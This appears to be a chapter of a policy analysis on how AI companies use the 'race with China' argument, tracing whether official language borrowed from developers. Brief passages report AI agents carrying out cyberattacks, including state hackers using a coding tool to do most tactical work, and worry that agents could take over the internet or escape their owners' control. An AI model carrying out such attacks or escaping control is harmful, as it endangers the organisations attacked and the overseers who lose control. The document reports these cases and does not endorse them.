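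Anthropic's fullest statement to Congress is *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), which its head of national security gave on 2 December 2025. Chhabra describes competition along three lines: building the most capable models, spreading American AI abroad, and adopting it at home, especially in national security. He acknowledges that China is ahead in electricity, manufacturing and the number of science and engineering graduates, but says its main weakness is chips, the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let it close the gap. He concludes that "the race is ours to lose."

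Chhabra makes four requests:

- stricter controls on AI chips, which would cover models close in performance to Nvidia's best
- tighter controls, matched by allies, on the machines that make chips
- an end to remote access, so that Chinese companies can't rent computing power or use American frontier models through foreign subsidiaries
- a voluntary set of standards for "trusted AI", which the United States would develop with its allies

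Each of these requests would help Anthropic commercially. The chip and equipment controls would slow down Chinese developers whose models compete with its own. Chhabra says that a "natural outcome" of the trusted AI standards would be a stronger preference for American models in allied markets. He also urges the government to buy from all the American frontier developers, including Anthropic. The commercial benefit doesn't count against the requests, and the testimony supports them with more evidence than most race claims have. But an account that mentioned only Anthropic's concern for national security would be incomplete.

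The testimony also describes a decision that went against Anthropic's financial interest. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that have majority owners based in China or other restricted countries. It says this put national security ahead of its "near-term profit interest", and that to its knowledge no other frontier developer had gone as far. A company that didn't believe what it said about China would have been less likely to turn away paying customers. It is unclear how much this cost Anthropic, because Chhabra gives no figure. The ban may also have protected Anthropic from rivals that train their models on its outputs. Chhabra also asks Congress and the administration to consider restricting such access across the whole industry, which would remove Anthropic's disadvantage.

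Chhabra also reports that hackers backed by the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding tool to attack about 30 organisations, and that the AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Few companies volunteer that their product has helped foreign spies, but the story supports his argument about China. It also supports demand for something Anthropic makes, since he says the answer is "better AI for defense".

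Chhabra, who had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, also says that the administration didn't act decisively or quickly enough to extend the American lead. He may have been admitting that he and his colleagues had done too little, though the remark was unlikely to offend the subcommittee's Republican chairman.

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for launching autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance. The refusal was Anthropic's most expensive decision, and it had little to do with China. Defense Secretary Hegseth called the company a national security risk, Trump barred federal agencies from using its tools, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI quickly made its own deal with the Pentagon. Marantz says Altman had been negotiating for the contract privately while publicly saying he stood with Anthropic.

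The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue and official favour for some of its principles. It also counts against the theory that the company talks about China just to win government contracts. It is not evidence that Anthropic is right about China, because the company could have refused on principle even if its views on China were wrong.

Amodei came to favour stricter regulation over this period. In January 2026 he published a 19,000-word essay on AI's risks. Semafor summarised it as arguing that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. Quartz thought it read partly as a "positioning statement". That June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explained that Anthropic had previously asked mainly for transparency, because nobody could yet tell what form the risks would take and premature rules might have missed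 them. The abilities of its Mythos model had persuaded him that transparency was no longer enough. He now wanted independent experts to test every frontier model for four kinds of danger, and the government to have the power to block a release.

Amodei makes the race claim most strongly in the same essay, where he writes that a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind could be like Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. He again calls for democracies to form a coalition, share chips within it and deny them to adversaries. He also criticises the "common instinct" to treat AI as a matter of trade policy and of spreading American technology around the world. Six months earlier, Chhabra had told the Senate that the Trump administration "wisely advocated" spreading American technology. Anthropic could consistently hold that doing so is useful but secondary, though its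 message to Congress was friendlier to the administration's policy than its message to the public.

Binding rules on the AI industry would burden Anthropic as well as its American competitors, but a company that already spends heavily on safety testing would have less to change. Amodei also wants the government's power to block releases to be limited to the four dangers and used without favouritism, so the proposal doesn't look designed to put Anthropic's rivals out of business. It might still do so, depending on how much the tests cost, especially for small developers.

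### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed by the attacks that OpenAI's agents had carried out. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

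He says calls for a pause in 2023 "made little sense", because researchers could not learn much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones available then. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models were strong enough to learn from, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

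The plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, much as banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately, whatever its competitors did.

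Amodei would slow AI development only as far as the United States can keep its lead over China. He says that developers could use the extra time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that he also asks Washington to keep advanced AI chips and chip-making machines out of China, and to act against smuggling and remote access. Chip controls widen the US lead, which leaves more time for safety. With a two-year lead, the United States could lose a year and still be ahead, which it couldn't do with a lead of two months.

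In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a critique of the essay, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and is willing to grant that his concern is genuine. But he points out that Anthropic was winning. It had just made a profit in two consecutive quarters, was overtaking OpenAI, and was preparing to sell shares to the public, citing a market that it put at $30 trillion. A company in that position has an obvious reason to like an agreement under which nobody speeds up. Karpf also doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

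Rivals supported the plan, which would be surprising if it served only the leader. Musk replied "Dario is right" within hours, and Altman said that OpenAI would take similar steps, according to *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The article takes the agreement as evidence that all three companies wanted to preserve their dominance of the market, and notes that they were still expanding their computing power and developing new models. The agreement is consistent with that explanation, but also with the three competitors having seen the same alarming evidence. Statements of support can't show which explanation is right, because a company can make them without changing what it does. It would help to see whether a company slows down when its rivals don't.

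Anthropic has taken some steps of that kind. By November it was working with embedded evaluators and had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. This is the company's own account, but outsiders can at least partly check examples such as the ban on Chinese-owned customers, the delayed release of Mythos and the break with the Pentagon.

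He also admits to a tension in Anthropic's strategy. The company hopes to start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety practices to avoid losing staff and customers. This works better if Anthropic leads, but leading also speeds up the whole field. The admission is to his credit, but it also shows how convenient the theory is, since it gives a company that wants to make AI safer the same reason to be first as one that only wants to make money.

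In Part 2, Amodei calls a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He still wants the United States to seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and he praises the White House for setting up a hotline with Beijing to report AI incidents.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a marginal advantage in one model would turn into military domination, and why model quality should matter more than factories, energy or alliances. He also asks why, if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of these, anyone should assume that the United States would still control it. That last question is a serious one for Amodei, who treats AI as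 a weapon under its owner's control when he writes about China, but as something that may escape that control when he writes about safety. The two views are compatible if only careful developers keep control. The case for an American lead then depends on American developers being more careful than Chinese ones, and Amodei wrote his essay because he thought they weren't being careful enough.

China's commerce ministry treated Amodei's essay as more evidence that the United States wants "technological hegemony in AI", although it was a company executive's blog post and the American president had already dismissed its main proposal. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted both cooperation with China and restrictions on it. The two are compatible, since the United States negotiated nuclear arms limits with the Soviet Union while restricting technology exports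 to it, but the restrictions may make an agreement harder to reach. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University made a better point, that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

### Google and Meta

Google has said much less. Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI laboratory DeepMind, seldom speaks publicly about China, according to 观察者网's *“不能让中国追上”，美国AI巨头越来越鹰* (2026), a Chinese news site's retelling of an article in *The Guardian*. One exception came in February 2025, when Hassabis and a colleague wrote on Google's blog that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead it. The same post announced new AI principles that dropped Google's 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons. The race claim thus came with a decision that opened up military business, although Google presented the decision as cooperation between companies and democratic governments.

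A company can have a stake in the race argument without making it. Google asked for the same federal override of state AI laws as its competitors, so it would benefit if Congress granted the override because of what other companies say about China.

Meta's record is longer and less consistent. In 2016, while he was courting the Chinese government, Mark Zuckerberg went for a well-publicised jog around Tiananmen Square. In 2018, after a scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, he told the Senate that Chinese technology companies were "a real strategic and competitive threat". If the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, he said, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Transformer treats this as an early use of the race as an argument against regulation.

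Zuckerberg may have learned something about Chinese companies in those two years, and the competition was real. But his business interests had also changed, because by 2018 his hopes of getting Facebook into China had faded considerably and he had much more reason to fear Congress.

In 2025 the Meta-funded American Edge Project ran advertisements warning of an AI race with China, and its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead". Meta also set up two political funds, one focused on AI policy in California and the other on candidates for state office. Spending on advertising and elections is not the kind of cost that makes a claim more credible, because a company will spend the money if it expects the resulting laws to be worth more than the campaign, whether or not China is about to surge ahead.

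### Scale AI and Palantir

The companies that sell AI to the armed forces have the simplest interest, because their claim implies that the government should buy what they make. Scale AI, which prepares data for training and testing AI models, marked Trump's second inauguration with a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* that read, "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." A code below the message linked to a letter from the company's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, with a five-point plan.

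Wang had made a similar case to a House Armed Services subcommittee. He said that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI, and that the country which puts new technology to military use fastest and best will win. Readers can check the first claim if Wang specified whose spending he meant. Private American companies spend far more on AI than Chinese ones, so he could only have been comparing government spending, or some share of government budgets. The second claim is a theory of war with some historical support, and it matches Scale's business of helping the military use new technology.

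Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which makes software for analysing military and intelligence data, puts the choice more starkly: "either: we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI". This leaves out the current situation, in which several countries have AI and none of them owns it. Karp also offers people who worry about what Palantir's products do to privacy an argument about values, which someone with no shares in the company could accept. He told an interviewer in 2025 that surveillance was a real danger, but that Americans would have far fewer rights if their country lost its lead, 观察者网 reports.

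Transformer reports that Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022 and that Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. An "up to" figure is usually a ceiling, and the government may spend much less. The contracts show that both companies had a large stake in the Pentagon's view of China, whether or not Wang's and Karp's warnings helped win them.

Wang also shows how poorly a stake predicts what someone will say. Less than two months after the advertisement, he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warned against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Scale could have expected plenty of work from such a project, so his opposition deserves more weight than his enthusiasm for winning the "AI War". But the paper also recommended competing with China, and it did not call for limits on Scale's existing military business.

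### Disagreements and changes of position

The developers agree that China is a competitor, but on little else. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls and argued in a May 2026 paper that a lasting American lead depends on them. Altman doubts that they will be enough. Nvidia and a trade group whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have opposed strengthening the controls. Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI start-ups, cited China in an essay against safety regulation, writing that China's winning global dominance was "the single greatest risk of AI". Amodei also considers that one of the greatest risks, but he wants regulation.

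These differences follow the companies' business interests fairly closely. They suggest that a company's view of China influences its policy requests less than its public statements imply. They also mean that citing what "the industry" thinks can't settle a question about China.

| Developer | Earlier position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2023: a federal agency should license powerful models | May 2025: regulation should not slow companies down. September 2026: governments should test models more closely |
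| Anthropic | 2025: transparency rules and chip controls | June 2026: mandatory testing. September 2026: slower development, with chip controls kept |
| Google | 2018: no AI for weapons | February 2025: promise dropped; democracies should lead in AI |
| Meta | 2016: seeks entry to China | 2018 onwards: cites Chinese competition against restrictions |
| Scale AI | January 2025: America must win the "AI War" | March 2025: Wang opposes a Manhattan Project for superintelligence |

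AI changed a great deal over these years, so developers could reasonably change their minds. A useful check is whether they say what changed. Amodei names events, such as the Mythos results and the attacks by OpenAI's agents, so others can judge whether those events justify his new position. Altman's move from supporting licensing in 2023 to light regulation in 2025 is harder to explain by changes in AI, because the models became more capable in between, which would ordinarily strengthen the case for a licence. The change in Washington explains it more easily, because the new administration disliked regulation and liked data centres.

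Marantz gives another reason for Altman's early enthusiasm for rules. The public was tired of boastful technology executives, he says, so "please regulate me" turned out to be "a very good sales pitch", especially for recruiting researchers who were afraid of AI. Anthropic recruits in a similar way. Amodei writes that many of its staff joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Warning about AI's dangers can help a company attract talent and customers, much as warning about China can help it attract public money.

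### Interests among the critics

Critics of the race claim also have interests at stake. The Global Times belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, and China would benefit if the United States sold it more chips. By the rule above, the newspaper's accusation that American developers want to dominate the market is worth checking, but its publication there is almost no evidence that it is true, because the Global Times would probably make the same accusation whatever the developers' motives were.

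Transformer's article deserves more credit. It discloses that the outlet's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic, which the foundation's former chief executive joined in 2025. The article criticises both companies and names its own funder among the groups that shaped the Biden administration's thinking about China. An outlet protecting its income would have left that out. However, its author had also co-written a forthcoming paper that makes the same argument, so she had a professional reason to find the pattern she describes. Readers can check many of her examples against hearing records, advertisements and contracts, and judge the motives for themselves.

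## Tracing official language back to developers

When an official repeats something an AI company has said, the idea sometimes came from the company. But companies also copy officials, and both may have read the same think-tank report.

### How to test for borrowing

The first step is to find the earliest date on which each side made the claim, because a company can't be the source of a claim that officials made first. Those dates may be years before the speech or report that caught the reader's attention.

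Shared wording helps trace official language to developers only if it is unusual. "Leadership" and "falling behind" are too common to be evidence of copying, but an odd phrase or a repeated mistake can be strong evidence. In March 2025 OpenAI (2025) sent the White House its proposals for the planned AI Action Plan. The letter opens by quoting one of Trump's executive orders but drops "AI" from the phrase "America's global AI dominance". If an official document had later quoted the order with the same omission, its author would probably have copied the quotation from OpenAI.

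A reader can also compare what a company requested with what it got, and check who wrote the official text, whom they cited and who was paying for advertisements at the time. Each of these signs has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What suggests borrowing | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | The company made the claim first | Officials said it earlier, somewhere less prominent |
| Wording | Both texts share an unusual phrase or mistake | Both copied a third text, or the company was flattering officials by quoting them |
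| Results | The government granted a specific request that few others had made | Officials already wanted the policy |
| People | The official used to work for the company | The company and the government both hired someone who already held the view |
| Citations | The official text cites the company | The company was the best source for a fact |
| Paid campaigns | Politicians adopt a slogan after the advertisements run | The campaign chose politicians who already agreed |

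Direct evidence, such as a draft, an email or a participant's account, is better than any of these signs. We learn more about influence from the reports of David Sacks's phone call to Trump about the cybersecurity order than we could from any comparison of texts. Even when officials are proven to have borrowed a claim from a developer, that doesn't make the claim false, and officials ought to consult people who understand AI.

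### The 2021 commission

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Eric Schmidt, who had run Google for a decade, was its chair, and a former deputy defence secretary was vice-chair. Its 15 members included the chief executive of Oracle, the head of Amazon's cloud business, and senior AI specialists from Microsoft and Google, alongside academics and former officials.

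Part of the industry sat on this commission, so it makes little sense to ask whether the commission took its ideas from the industry. In the AI Now Institute's view, joint initiatives between government, the armed forces and technology companies turned the race claim from an occasional talking point into an institutional position. Schmidt is an example of how the roles can merge. In March 2021, the month of the final report, the Hoover Institution podcast *Eric Schmidt Talks About The Great Sino-US Tech War* (2021) introduced him as both a former Google chief and the commission's chairman, and he discussed how the United States could win the technology competition with China.

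The claim also predates the report. According to Transformer, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS ran a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* in 2017 that described a contest at least as consequential as the space race. Defense Secretary Mark Esper cited China's ambitions in 2019 when he urged technology companies to work with the military.

In its final report, the commission called for more federal money for AI research, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI suppliers, and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment. In 2020 it had also proposed a national computing infrastructure for AI researchers.

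The government adopted some of the commission's recommendations. The Pentagon's AI budget request roughly doubled between fiscal years 2022 and 2024, well short of the recommended fivefold rise. The proposed research infrastructure became a pilot programme, the National AI Research Resource, and was still one in 2025. The Biden administration went further on export controls than the commission had asked, restricting sales of advanced chips as well as equipment in October 2022.

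Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle sell cloud computing, so they stood to gain from Pentagon spending and closer ties with commercial suppliers. They had much less to gain from the equipment controls, under which American equipment makers lost some of their Chinese customers. Yet the government met the request for these controls more fully than any other. The members' business interests therefore do little to explain what the government adopted, though they may help explain what the commission asked for.

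The connection is easier to trace through the people behind the export controls. Transformer cites a *WIRED* report that attributed the key work to several people who had overlapped at Georgetown's research centre CSET and at the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had served on the commission and earlier researched existential risk at Oxford. Another was Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House and later became Anthropic's head of national security.

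Chhabra worked on Biden's chip controls before he joined Anthropic, whose requests to Congress in 2025 strongly resembled those controls. In his case, the ideas moved from the government to the developer, so the resemblance alone doesn't show that the company shaped the policy.

### The submissions to the AI Action Plan

The AI Action Plan is a better test because the companies' requests are public and dated. The White House asked for comments in February 2025. Anthropic replied on 6 March, and OpenAI and Google on 13 March. The White House published the plan on 23 July.

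Trump's order of 23 January had already made "global AI dominance" national policy, so the race wording at the start of the plan did not originate in these submissions. OpenAI and Google quoted the order in theirs, and Anthropic (2025) wrote that it wanted to strengthen America's "dominance and leadership". The order also contains the phrase "human flourishing", which appears in both OpenAI's letter and the government's summary of its *AI Action Plan*. A reader who saw only the letter and the plan could easily credit OpenAI with both phrases.

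In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri writes that AI companies "echo" officials' rhetoric, and the dates support him here. OpenAI and Google also quoted a speech Vice President Vance had given in Paris in February. Flattery is a likely reason, because people who want something from an administration often present it as the administration's own idea. The plan's comparison with the space race, which Asia Times quotes, appears in neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's submission.

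None of this rules out earlier influence. Companies had been warning about China for years before January 2025, and their warnings may have affected the people who wrote Trump's order.

#### Counting mentions of China

Transformer correctly counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's letter, but only five of them use the words "China" or "Chinese". The other 31 use "PRC" (People's Republic of China) or "CCP" (Chinese Communist Party). Anthropic's submission uses "China" or "Chinese" six times, so a search for those words alone would make Anthropic look slightly more preoccupied with China than OpenAI.

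OpenAI's choice of words also matters, because "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI" sounds more threatening than "Chinese AI". Anthropic often wrote about "adversaries" without naming a country. In its first nine pages, Google's 12-page *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) mentions China only in a passage about patents.

Transformer adds that OpenAI invoked China in every policy proposal. This is true if one reads the letter's summary and detailed sections together, but the summary of the export proposal and the detailed section on government use of AI don't mention China.

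#### Requests and results

The table compares the main requests with the plan, as reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), and with other decisions from the same year.

| Request | Who asked | What the government did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override state laws on frontier models | OpenAI, Google | Told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding funds | Altered |
| Faster permits for data centres and power | All three | Promised fast-tracking, and Trump signed an order | Granted |
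| Faster government adoption of AI | All three | Made it one of the plan's aims | Granted |
| Protect training on copyrighted work | OpenAI, Google | Made no such recommendation in the plan's sections on regulation and datasets | Not granted there |
| Keep the federal AI testing body | Anthropic; OpenAI suggested "reimagining" it | Kept it under a new name and gave it more work | Granted |
| Make rivals' AI an intelligence priority | Anthropic | Told agencies to prioritise and share such intelligence | Granted |
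| Collect new data on AI and jobs | Anthropic | Told agencies to study the data they already had, and planned a research hub | Altered |
| Common disclosure standards for developers | Anthropic | Left Anthropic still asking after the plan came out | Not granted |
| Stop sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Anthropic | Blocked sales, then allowed them | Granted, then reversed |
| Revise Biden's "diffusion rule" on chip exports | OpenAI to admit more countries to the top tier; Anthropic to close gaps; Google to lighten the burden | Announced in May 2025 that it would scrap the rule | Closest to Google |

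Anthropic's announcement that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its submission suggests that companies influenced the plan, but doesn't prove it. A company has reasons to claim influence, and the recommendations could reflect the submission without resulting from it.

The inference is also weaker because many others made requests. The law firm Mintz (2025) reports that the White House received 8,755 comments. With that many comments and more than 90 recommended actions in the plan, many respondents could find something they had asked for. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) found that several companies wanted federal preemption, permissive copyright rules and more infrastructure. Think tanks, business groups and civil society organisations also submitted proposals, as Just Security shows. The faster permits are therefore almost no evidence of any one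 company's influence, especially since the administration was already trying to expand the energy supply.

A request that only one of the three companies made is more informative. Anthropic asked the government to "elevate collection and analysis of adversarial AI development to a top intelligence priority". Four months later the plan told agencies to "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects". This is the most promising match in the table because the request came first and the idea is fairly specific, although intelligence agencies have reason to watch rivals' technology without a company's request. The case for tracing the instruction to Anthropic would be weaker if a think tank had made the same request or an earlier government document had included the same instruction.

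Differences in detail can be evidence against borrowing, as the request about jobs shows. Anthropic wanted the Census Bureau to add questions about AI to the American Time Use Survey and the Annual Business Survey. The plan instead names the Business Trends and Outlook Survey and relies on data that agencies already collect. Officials may have read Anthropic's suggestion and found a cheaper way to act on it, or they may have had the idea independently.

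Some matches have an older source. In its March 2025 submission, Google asked for better access to computing power for researchers, and the plan supports this through the National AI Research Resource. But that programme goes back to the 2021 commission's proposals, so the submission can't have been its origin. A reader might still see Google's influence in those proposals, because the company's former chief executive chaired the commission.

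#### Did the race argument help?

OpenAI made its most dramatic race argument about copyright. It warned that if Chinese developers could train on any data and American companies lost the protection of fair use (the rule that allows some copying without permission), then "the race for AI is effectively over". The request was one of its least successful. Trump expressed sympathy with the companies when he launched the plan, but American courts decide what counts as fair use, and only Congress could change the law.

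OpenAI's request to preempt state laws faced a similar problem. A footnote in its letter acknowledged that preemption would require an act of Congress. The White House therefore used its power over federal funding, and added that the federal government should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent" laws. The government's ability to grant a request seems to have mattered more than how often the company mentioned China.

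The export rules are the clearest evidence that "the industry" did not dictate policy, because the three companies wanted different things. Meyer (2025) noted in *Fortune* that they disagreed about regulation and about how to thwart China. OpenAI wanted to keep the diffusion rule's three tiers of countries but put more countries in the top one. Anthropic wanted to lower the number of chips that middle-tier countries could buy without review, which was then 1,700 Nvidia H100s. Google complained that the rule disproportionately burdened American cloud companies but did not ask for its repeal. Whatever the government did, at least one company could have said it got something it asked for.

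Nvidia also had a large interest in the H20 decision. Phenomenal World (2025) describes how the government blocked H20 sales, then allowed them after Nvidia's chief executive lobbied for them. Policy matched each company's wishes for a time, but the evidence of influence is stronger for Nvidia than for Anthropic because Nvidia's success came later and followed known lobbying.

The plan also contains measures that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic requested. Under one, the government is to buy language models only from developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias". Removing such bias was a political priority of the administration. Another funds research into how AI systems work internally. These measures show that officials also drew on sources other than the leading developers.

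#### Who wrote it, and whom they knew

The plan's main staff drafter was Dean Ball, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*. He was the policy analyst who had criticised the 2024 call for a Manhattan Project for AGI. Ball had published a great deal about AI policy before he entered government, so his essays are another possible source for the plan, and a comparison limited to company submissions would miss them.

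The plan cites mainly laws and executive orders, so its language can't be traced to the companies through citations. The lack of citations to companies is only weak evidence that the plan didn't borrow from them, because OpenAI's letter allows the government to reuse its contents "without attribution", in a sentence the White House had asked respondents to include.

Transformer lists many connections between the administration and technology investors. Before entering government, Sriram Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz and Michael Kratsios was a managing director at Scale AI. David Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Vance had worked for the investor Peter Thiel, who gave $15 million to support his 2022 Senate campaign. Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, together about 2.5 per cent of its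 record $239 million.

These connections show that companies had access to officials, but not which ideas came from whom. Kratsios had worked in Trump's first White House before he joined Scale, so he may have taken a government view of China to the company. Krishnan rejected a claim popular in the industry, calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

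### "When the Chips are Down"

"When the Chips are Down" (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, is the broadest attempt to trace the race claim to companies. They argue that the technology industry used the claim to promote a broad agenda that included export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. They follow the claim from 2017 onwards and compare what companies said in advertisements, white papers and hearings with what the companies wanted and what governments did. Liu's article in Transformer presents much of the same material for general readers.

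This method is good at showing a pattern of use. The many examples, from Zuckerberg's Senate testimony in 2018 to OpenAI's letter in 2025, are strong evidence that companies also mention China when they are discussing things other than national security. The method is much weaker at showing causes. It only collects cases where somebody made the claim about China, so it can't show how often companies got what they wanted without it. It is also difficult to tell whether a company persuaded officials or told them what they already believed.

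In Transformer's account, the same race claim supported opposite policies under two presidents. Under Biden, officials worried about AGI tried to keep advanced chips away from China. Under Trump, officials who doubted that AGI was close wanted as much of the world as possible to run on American technology, and Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to use American chips than for China to develop its own. The policy changed along with the people in office and the companies and foundations close to them, which suggests that access to officials may matter more than the race claim itself. However, Trump could also have changed the policy for reasons unrelated to the companies.

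Transformer's account mistakenly lists model weights (the trained parameters of an AI model) among the items covered by the October 2022 export controls. The government first restricted them in the diffusion rule of January 2025. The error matters for tracing official language back to developers, because by 2025 the leading developers had been lobbying on AI for much longer than they had in October 2022.

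In a separate paper, which Rendall and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the stronger claim that the story of China racing to reach superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Even if he is right, that term covers officials, academics and think tanks as well as companies, so his conclusion leaves open which of them started the story.

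### The Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024

Hearing transcripts should help trace borrowed language because they record who spoke first. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses at six hearings on AI held by a Senate judiciary subcommittee, grouping passages by theme. She identified three beliefs that industry witnesses expressed and senators shared: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American AI companies advance the country's values and interests. She calls the last belief "AI nationalism".

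Leach's best evidence that officials picked up language from developers concerns AI's benefits. At the first hearing, Sam Altman said that AI might one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but added that current systems couldn't do so. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal gave the same two examples without that caveat. The order is consistent with Blumenthal borrowing from Altman, and Leach is right to worry about the missing caveat. But these are probably the two most common examples of AI's potential benefits, so Blumenthal could have heard them almost anywhere.

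Leach writes that senators took up AI nationalism after industry representatives had laid it out, but the order of the hearings contradicts this. Her first example, Senator Chris Coons, worried at the first hearing about China building AI that reinforces Communist Party values. The industry witness who warned against "the Chinese model approach" testified at the fifth. Leach also quotes an Nvidia executive on preserving the American lead and places him at the first hearing, but her appendix lists him only at the third. The order is also wrong for a metaphor about inevitability. Senator Cory Booker used the image of an AI genie that nobody could put back in the bottle two hearings before the Nvidia executive did.

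The hearings provide no evidence that senators learned the race claim from the witnesses. But these dates don't rule out industry influence, because the senators might have met executives privately or read interviews with them before the hearings.

Leach coded the testimony alone, so her coding can't be compared with a second reader's. Her description of the witnesses as overwhelmingly from industry is also questionable. In one place she counts ten industry representatives among 16 participants, although 21 people testified. Her appendix classifies Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, two academics known for urging stricter regulation, as partly from industry. The choice of witnesses could still have given companies an advantage over absent critics, since only witnesses can answer senators' questions.

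### Paid campaigns

Some companies pay other organisations to promote the race claim to voters and politicians. A reader who sees the claim in an advertisement should check who funds the advertiser, whose name may not suggest any connection with AI. For example, few people who saw the American Edge Project's advertisements would have guessed that Meta funds the group.

Influencer campaigns, such as the one by the group Build American AI, make the source of a message harder to trace. When dozens of people on social media express the same worry about China, they appear to have reached it independently. If one organisation paid them all, their posts together count as only one piece of evidence about what people think.

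When officials and campaigners make similar claims at the same time, one may not have followed the other. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation on AI regulation. Two men attacked the event. Doug Kelly, chief executive of the American Edge Project, said that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign against data centres. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation "set the global standard". Bessent's phrase closely resembles the opening of the administration's Action Plan, published the previous summer, which is a more likely source than Kelly.

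Leading the Future, the election fund launched by OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz, said it would support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda". If those candidates later make the race claim in Congress, the fund may have helped elect people who already believed it, without changing anyone's mind. A politician who changed position after receiving the money would be better evidence of persuasion, particularly if local voters had not changed theirs.

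Election results are also a poor guide to whether voters accept the race claim. A group's candidates can lose because the other party had a good year, or win because they were safe incumbents, whatever its advertisements contained.

### Funders of the critics and safety groups

The same tests apply to organisations that warn about AI or criticise the companies. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a foundation that gets its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and focuses partly on global catastrophic risks. It funded CSET and RAND, two of the institutions that, in Transformer's view, shaped Biden's China policy. It also supported the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Someone who is suspicious when a former Scale AI manager joins the White House should ask similar questions about a fellow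 placed with a foundation's help. One difference is that a foundation doesn't sell AI to the government, though it may still want a particular policy.

The foundation funds both Transformer and the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. Leach mentions limitations of another safety organisation, the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. She points readers to a *Politico* report on the $665 million in cryptocurrency behind the institute.

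Safety researchers may also be the source of the most distinctive phrase in the race debate. Transformer reports that Biden officials became concerned about "decisive strategic advantage" after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, before OpenAI existed. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Jason Matheny researched existential risk before working at the White House. Officials could also have picked up the phrase from one of the many other people who had read Bostrom by then, including the founders of several AI companies. But on this evidence, the claim that the winner of the AI race would gain a decisive strategic advantage began with academics who were worried about AI, and developers adopted it later.

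## Checking what is said about China

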